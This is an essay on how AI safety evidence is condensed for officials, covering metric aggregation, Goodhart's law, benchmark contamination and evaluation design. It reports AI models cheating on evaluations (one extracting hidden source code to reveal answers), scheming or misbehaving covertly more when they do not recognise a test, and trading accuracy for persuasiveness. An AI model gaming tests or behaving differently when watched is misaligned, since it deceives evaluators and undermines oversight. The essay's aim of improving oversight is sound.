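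Overgeneralizing may be a longer-lasting fault in AI summaries. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. Models often turned a limited finding into a general one, and asking them to be accurate did not solve the problem. This is serious for a safety document, because the limits are often the most important part. For example, "GPT-6.2 Astra took over a secure network in every run" is a true summary of AISI's test, but a reader who isn't told that safeguards were disabled will misjudge the danger from the public version.

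Readers cannot tell from an AI model's prose whether its explanation has left something out. People who struggle to explain something often hesitate or write badly, which alerts their readers, but a model writes just as fluently about a doubtful claim as about a well-supported one. Its text can also be convincing but wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes experiments in which models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

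An official who has read a clear AI-written summary of a safety case may feel well informed but be unable to name a weakness in the case. As a precaution, the official can ask the model for the strongest reasons to reject the conclusion, with page numbers, and then read those pages. The official can also explain the case aloud to a specialist who has read it. Both precautions take longer than reading the summary, but much less time than reading the whole report.

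### When trust is enough

Overseers can have good grounds to trust a conclusion without understanding it, but those who understand it also know what it depends on, so they can tell when it has stopped being true. Suppose a reliable evaluator reports that a model is safe to release because the company can shut it down within a day. A month later, the company lets customers download copies. A minister who only trusted the report may think the model is still safe, but one who followed the reasoning will realise that nobody can now shut it down, even without knowing how the model works.

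Trust can be enough for narrow factual questions that competent people would answer the same way. A judge does not need to repeat 499 test runs or check a confidence interval if an independent evaluator with full access has done so. Trust can also be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, such as approving a small update to a model that runs only on the company's servers, provided somebody is watching for problems and would report them. In an emergency there may be no alternative. A minister with an hour to decide whether to suspend a model will have to act on the institute's advice and examine the reasoning afterwards.

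Other decisions require the overseer to follow the argument. The most important is whether a system is safe enough, which is partly a value judgment that no evaluator has the authority to make. Some decisions, such as letting a company publish a model's weights for anyone to download, can't be reversed if the adviser turns out to be wrong. Legislators also need to understand the reasons behind a general rule, because officials will apply it to models that the advisers never saw.

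Overseers cannot rely on trust alone when good experts disagree. If AISI thought a model too dangerous to release and METR did not, a minister who chose the more reassuring adviser would be making the decision without admitting it. The minister should ask both what they disagree about. If they have different test results, more testing could help. If they accept the same results but differ over how much danger justifies a delay, the minister has to decide and defend the decision to Parliament.

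People rarely need technical skill to follow an argument at this level. In the SecureBio case, a minister would need to know that the model had two layers of protection, that one failed in an early version, that OpenAI repaired it, and that SecureBio tested the repair. The minister could then ask what would happen if both layers failed at once.

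## When does making a risk easier to understand lead to worse decisions?

Anyone who condenses technical evidence for a minister has to leave something out, and the result depends on what they omit. Some changes make a document easier to follow but no less precise. For example, a writer can define "unacceptable risk", put the conclusion on the first page and list the assumptions without removing any information.

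Another way to simplify a document is to merge several risks into a single score, which removes information. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives AI models harmful requests and awards one point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and nothing for full compliance. The 14 models tested had average scores from 0.17 to 1.00. Many models scored below 0.10 on requests involving automated decisions or advice in heavily regulated industries, while nearly all scored above 0.75 on requests for non-consensual nudity. A regulator who saw only an average of 0.5 would not know which requests the model refused.

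Writers also drop the conditions attached to a result. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on city planning, describes adjusting an image generator to suit the preferences of people in Montréal. Residents then compared its pictures with those of the original version. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 the original and 1,100 neither. It is true that "among judgments that expressed a preference, 70% favoured the new version". Shortened to "70% favoured the new version", the claim is false, because only a third of all judgments did. The shorter version also leaves out the neutral answers, which Mushkani treats as a sign that the city has something to discuss.

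Replacing a range with a single number can hide the possibility that a system breaks the law. Suppose testers estimate that a filter stops between 96% and 98% of attacks. The figure "97%" is all a minister needs if the law requires 90%, but if it requires 97%, the minister needs the range, because the filter may not comply. Before cutting any detail, writers can ask whether a reader who knew it might decide differently.

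### An invented example of the trade-off

A less precise document can lead to better decisions if more people understand it. Suppose an overseer has to approve or reject a series of models. A precise report leads to the right decision 95% of the time when the overseer understands it, but the overseer misreads it in 30% of cases and then does no better than a coin toss. A plain metric leads to the right decision 85% of the time when the overseer understands it, but the overseer misreads it in 2% of cases.

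| Document | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| Precise report | 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.82 |
| Plain metric | 0.85 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.84 |
| Plain metric after developers learn to optimise for it, and its accuracy falls to 75% | 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.75 |

The plain metric does better with the initial figures, but small changes would erase its lead. The two documents would do equally well if the plain metric's accuracy fell from 85% to about 82%, or if better writing reduced misreadings of the precise report from 30% to about 24%.

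The example leaves out how much damage each mistake does, and including it could reverse the result. In 1,000 decisions, the precise report leads to 185 mistakes and the plain metric to 157. Suppose 20 of the report's mistakes and 60 of the metric's involve approving a dangerous model, and the rest involve rejecting a safe one. If approving a dangerous model does ten times as much damage as rejecting a safe one, the report's mistakes do 365 units of damage and the metric's do 697, almost twice as much, even though the metric leads to fewer mistakes.

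The coin toss is also a generous assumption, because people who misread a document often err in the same direction. Many readers of the 1975 reactor study did so when its summary made the figures look more certain than they were. But an overseer who is baffled by a precise report may realise it and ask for help, while one who has misunderstood a simple score probably won't.

### How a target stops measuring what people chose it for

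The fall from 85% to 75% in the example illustrates *Goodhart's law*. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the law in its best-known form, that once people aim at a measure, it no longer measures well.

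*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, uses Manheim and Garrabrant's list of four ways a measure can fail.

- In *regressional* failure, the top scorer was partly lucky, so its real ability is usually lower than its score.
- In *extremal* failure, the measure works over the normal range but not among the very highest scores.
- In *causal* failure, people raise the score without raising the ability, for example by memorising the answers.
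- In *adversarial* failure, somebody manipulates the measure on purpose.

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month or so before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, chance would have inflated the best score. If the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

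Companies could also train on data from the site. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team wants the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

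Faulty problems and memorised answers undermined SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test of 500 problems from public software projects. For a year and a half, companies used it to show how well their models could program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company abandoned it. Engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, a solution could pass only if a function had a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some official solutions, so they had evidently seen those solutions in training.

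These two faults made each other worse. At least 82 of the 500 problems were nearly impossible to solve from the instructions alone, so a good programmer could hardly have scored above 84%, while a model that had memorized the solutions could score higher. The best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly have reflected memory rather than coding ability, which OpenAI tracks as part of its own framework for dangerous capabilities.

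Leaks have since become more blatant. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models a test question and let them keep writing after they had answered it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of one coding test this way, including a spelling mistake. When the researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE fell from the best of the four (85.17) to the worst (68.55).

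That adjustment is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It may also miss questions that a model learned from but did not repeat word for word. The adjusted ranking is therefore no more reliable a guide to ability than the original, but an official can use the gap between the two scores to see which results to distrust.

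### A simple number with three values

Models can now manipulate a measure themselves. When METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon, in hours of human work, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

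| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Before this, METR's graph of time horizons had been "Exhibit A" for the rapid growth of AI abilities, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Anyone who added only the 11.3-hour figure to that graph would have followed METR's normal method and still misled readers. METR endorsed none of the three numbers. Legislators would most have wanted a measurement at this point, but METR could offer only its opinion, based on other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

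The damage also depends on how strongly people optimise for the metric. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses the gap between a measure and the real goal. Choosing a higher score still brings a better result if extreme errors in the measure are rarer than extreme differences in what people care about. If extreme errors are more common, they produce most of the top scores, and further optimisation becomes useless or even harmful. The same metric might therefore work well while officials only use it to follow the industry, but fail once a release worth billions of dollars depends on passing it.

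### When a model recognises the test

A safety score can be wrong even if nobody has leaked the questions, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use),

where *P* is how often a model does something in conditions that resemble a test or ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%, so it seems to pass. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of ordinary use, well above the limit.

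Running more tests and averaging the results would not reveal that a model behaves differently outside tests. Suppose one model behaves well in every test and badly everywhere else, while another behaves well half the time in both settings. If the two settings get equal weight, both models average 50% good behavior. Readers can tell the models apart only if they see a separate figure for each setting.

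It is still unclear how large the difference is in practice. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model guessed that the testers probably wanted it to carry out the order, and it did. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide stronger evidence of an effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that models in these experiments misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers introduced it.

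### Why officials hold on to numbers

Officials like numbers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials rely on them most when their authority is weak, because a fixed rule protects them from charges of bias. "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide," he writes. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict methods for comparing the costs and benefits of dams largely because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its decisions.

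Porter contrasts the Corps with Victorian actuaries. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted the public to be able to tell sound life insurers from unsound ones, but actuaries testified that no simple formula could replace expert judgment. Their objection was reasonable, but relying on their judgment also made it hard for outsiders to check their work. A profession's private judgment can be unfair or easy to manipulate, just as a number can.

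*Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, examines what happens when people convert different qualities into one unit. Doing so makes difficult comparisons easier, but it also makes it easier to ignore anything that doesn't fit the unit. Espeland had studied plans for an Arizona dam that would have flooded the Yavapai people's land. Planners could put a price on the land, but many Yavapai objected to treating it as something with a price. A single AI safety score that combined deaths, lost money and lost privacy would contain similar judgments about what people may trade for what, and most readers would never see them.

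Measuring people also changes how they behave. Espeland and Michael Sauder found that American law schools altered their admissions and spending to improve their positions in a magazine's rankings. AI regulators have few technical staff and face companies with large legal departments. Porter would expect officials in that position to want a fixed number. It would protect them from accusations of favouritism, but it would be hard to overrule when a model passed and the specialists were still worried.

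### Wei Dai's argument about hidden problems

Even an honest and accurate measure could do harm if it covered only the dangers that leaders understand. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues as follows:

1. Company leaders and policymakers understand some safety problems, such as models that help terrorists build biological weapons. They are unlikely to allow an AI's release while those problems look unsolved.
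2. They don't understand or notice some other problems, so they may allow a release while those remain.
3. Solving a problem that leaders understand removes a reason to wait, which brings the release forward.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the hidden problems.

Wei Dai concludes that work on well-understood problems may have little value, or even do harm, for someone trying to prevent human extinction. In Dai's view, making a hidden problem clear to leaders would be almost as good as solving it.

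Suppose a visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one will take six, and leaders will release a powerful AI as soon as the visible one is solved. At release, the hidden problem will still be two years from a solution. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in two years, the release will come earlier, when the hidden problem is still four years from a solution. But if competition forces a release after three years whatever happens, the extra work only helps, because one problem will be solved in time instead of none.

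The argument therefore depends heavily on whether leaders would delay a release because of a problem they understand, and several people who replied to Wei Dai doubted that they would. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected companies under competitive pressure to release a system even if clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought Anthropic would not delay a model because of flaws in the document that describes how it should behave, so improving that document would make the model safer without speeding up its release. Wei Dai answered that the argument could be restated to cover only problems likely to delay a release. The restated argument is logically sound but applies to far fewer problems.

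OpenAI's recent conduct fits both views. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it fixed a fault that SecureBio had found in an early version, though nobody outside the company knows whether it would have waited if the fix had taken a year. It also released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning was much harder to monitor.

Other replies questioned the division into visible and hidden problems. A technical problem that is familiar to researchers may still be one that policymakers have never noticed. Work on a half-understood problem can also make it clearer, for example by producing a demonstration that leaders can watch. One reply argued that safety work is best done just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can test their ideas on real systems and the risks are easiest to see. Wei Dai also cites a counterargument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have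 to solve some visible problems before they can make progress on the hidden ones.

The writer of another reply went further, and thought that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, as when models are trained on human ratings. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide it. A legislator who followed only the rate of detected misbehaviour would conclude that the later model was safer.

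Wei Dai's argument holds when an unsolved problem would delay a release and solving it wouldn't help with hidden problems. It doesn't hold up well as a general rule, because leaders often don't wait and many visible problems are connected to hidden ones. It also isn't a reason to avoid explaining risks, since a clear explanation of an unsolved problem gives leaders a reason to wait. The danger comes when leaders treat a list of solved problems as a list of all the problems. Wei Dai suggested in the discussion that this mistake may be the most important hidden problem, and writers of safety documents can help address it.

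### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most obvious remedy is a layered document that opens with a short, plain summary, as Britain's nuclear regulator expects. In the invented example, if a good summary reduced misreadings of the precise report from 30% to 10%, about 90% of decisions would be right, more than with the plain metric.

In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) had 749 internet users answer questions about companies' privacy policies. People given a layered policy, which offers a short version before the full one, answered faster but less accurately than people given an ordinary policy. This was probably because many stopped at the short version even when the answer was in the full one. Officials assessing AI risks have more at stake than people checking a website's policy, but they are also short of time. The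 short version they receive should therefore include any condition that could change their decision.

Reporting several metrics at once has better support. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested a "drug facts box", a short table that gives a medicine's benefits and side effects as separate figures. In one of their trials, 68% of people who saw the box chose the clearly more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the summaries from ordinary advertisements. An AI table could list the score for each type of risk, the score without leaked questions, and the results in test-like and ordinary conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend publishing both the plain difference between the test-like and ordinary results and a standardised version for comparing models. They think the plain difference is more useful for policy.

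Several metrics are harder to manipulate than one, but they also let a company advertise whichever looks best. An official should choose the metrics before the tests and require the company to report every result. Testers can also make manipulation harder by writing new questions in private. When *AIR-BENCH Live* updated its prompts, safety scores fell by 0.06 on average, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 0.20. Some of that fall may be because the new prompts are harder, so testers should run the old and new versions side by side for a while, as *AIR-BENCH Live* did.

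The third remedy is to list what nobody assessed, because readers seem to need the reminder. In laboratory games by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), one player could reveal or withhold a number, and a low number was bad news for that player. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and those who had to guess the number were not suspicious enough when it was withheld unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An overseer who approves a few models a year gets almost no such feedback.

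METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol discloses that the tests concentrated on what the model could do, not on whether its aims were safe. It also warns the public not to treat the tests as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also limit the claim itself. Instead of "the model rarely schemes", a developer would write, "The model schemed in 5% of runs that it may have recognised as tests. We have no estimate for ordinary use."

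There is less evidence that such a list would improve decisions about AI. A company could bury an important gap among fifty trivial ones, so the list should start with the gaps that could change the decision. The list will also miss any gaps its writers don't know about, so before a release, a regulator could publish the draft and give outside researchers two weeks to add to it.
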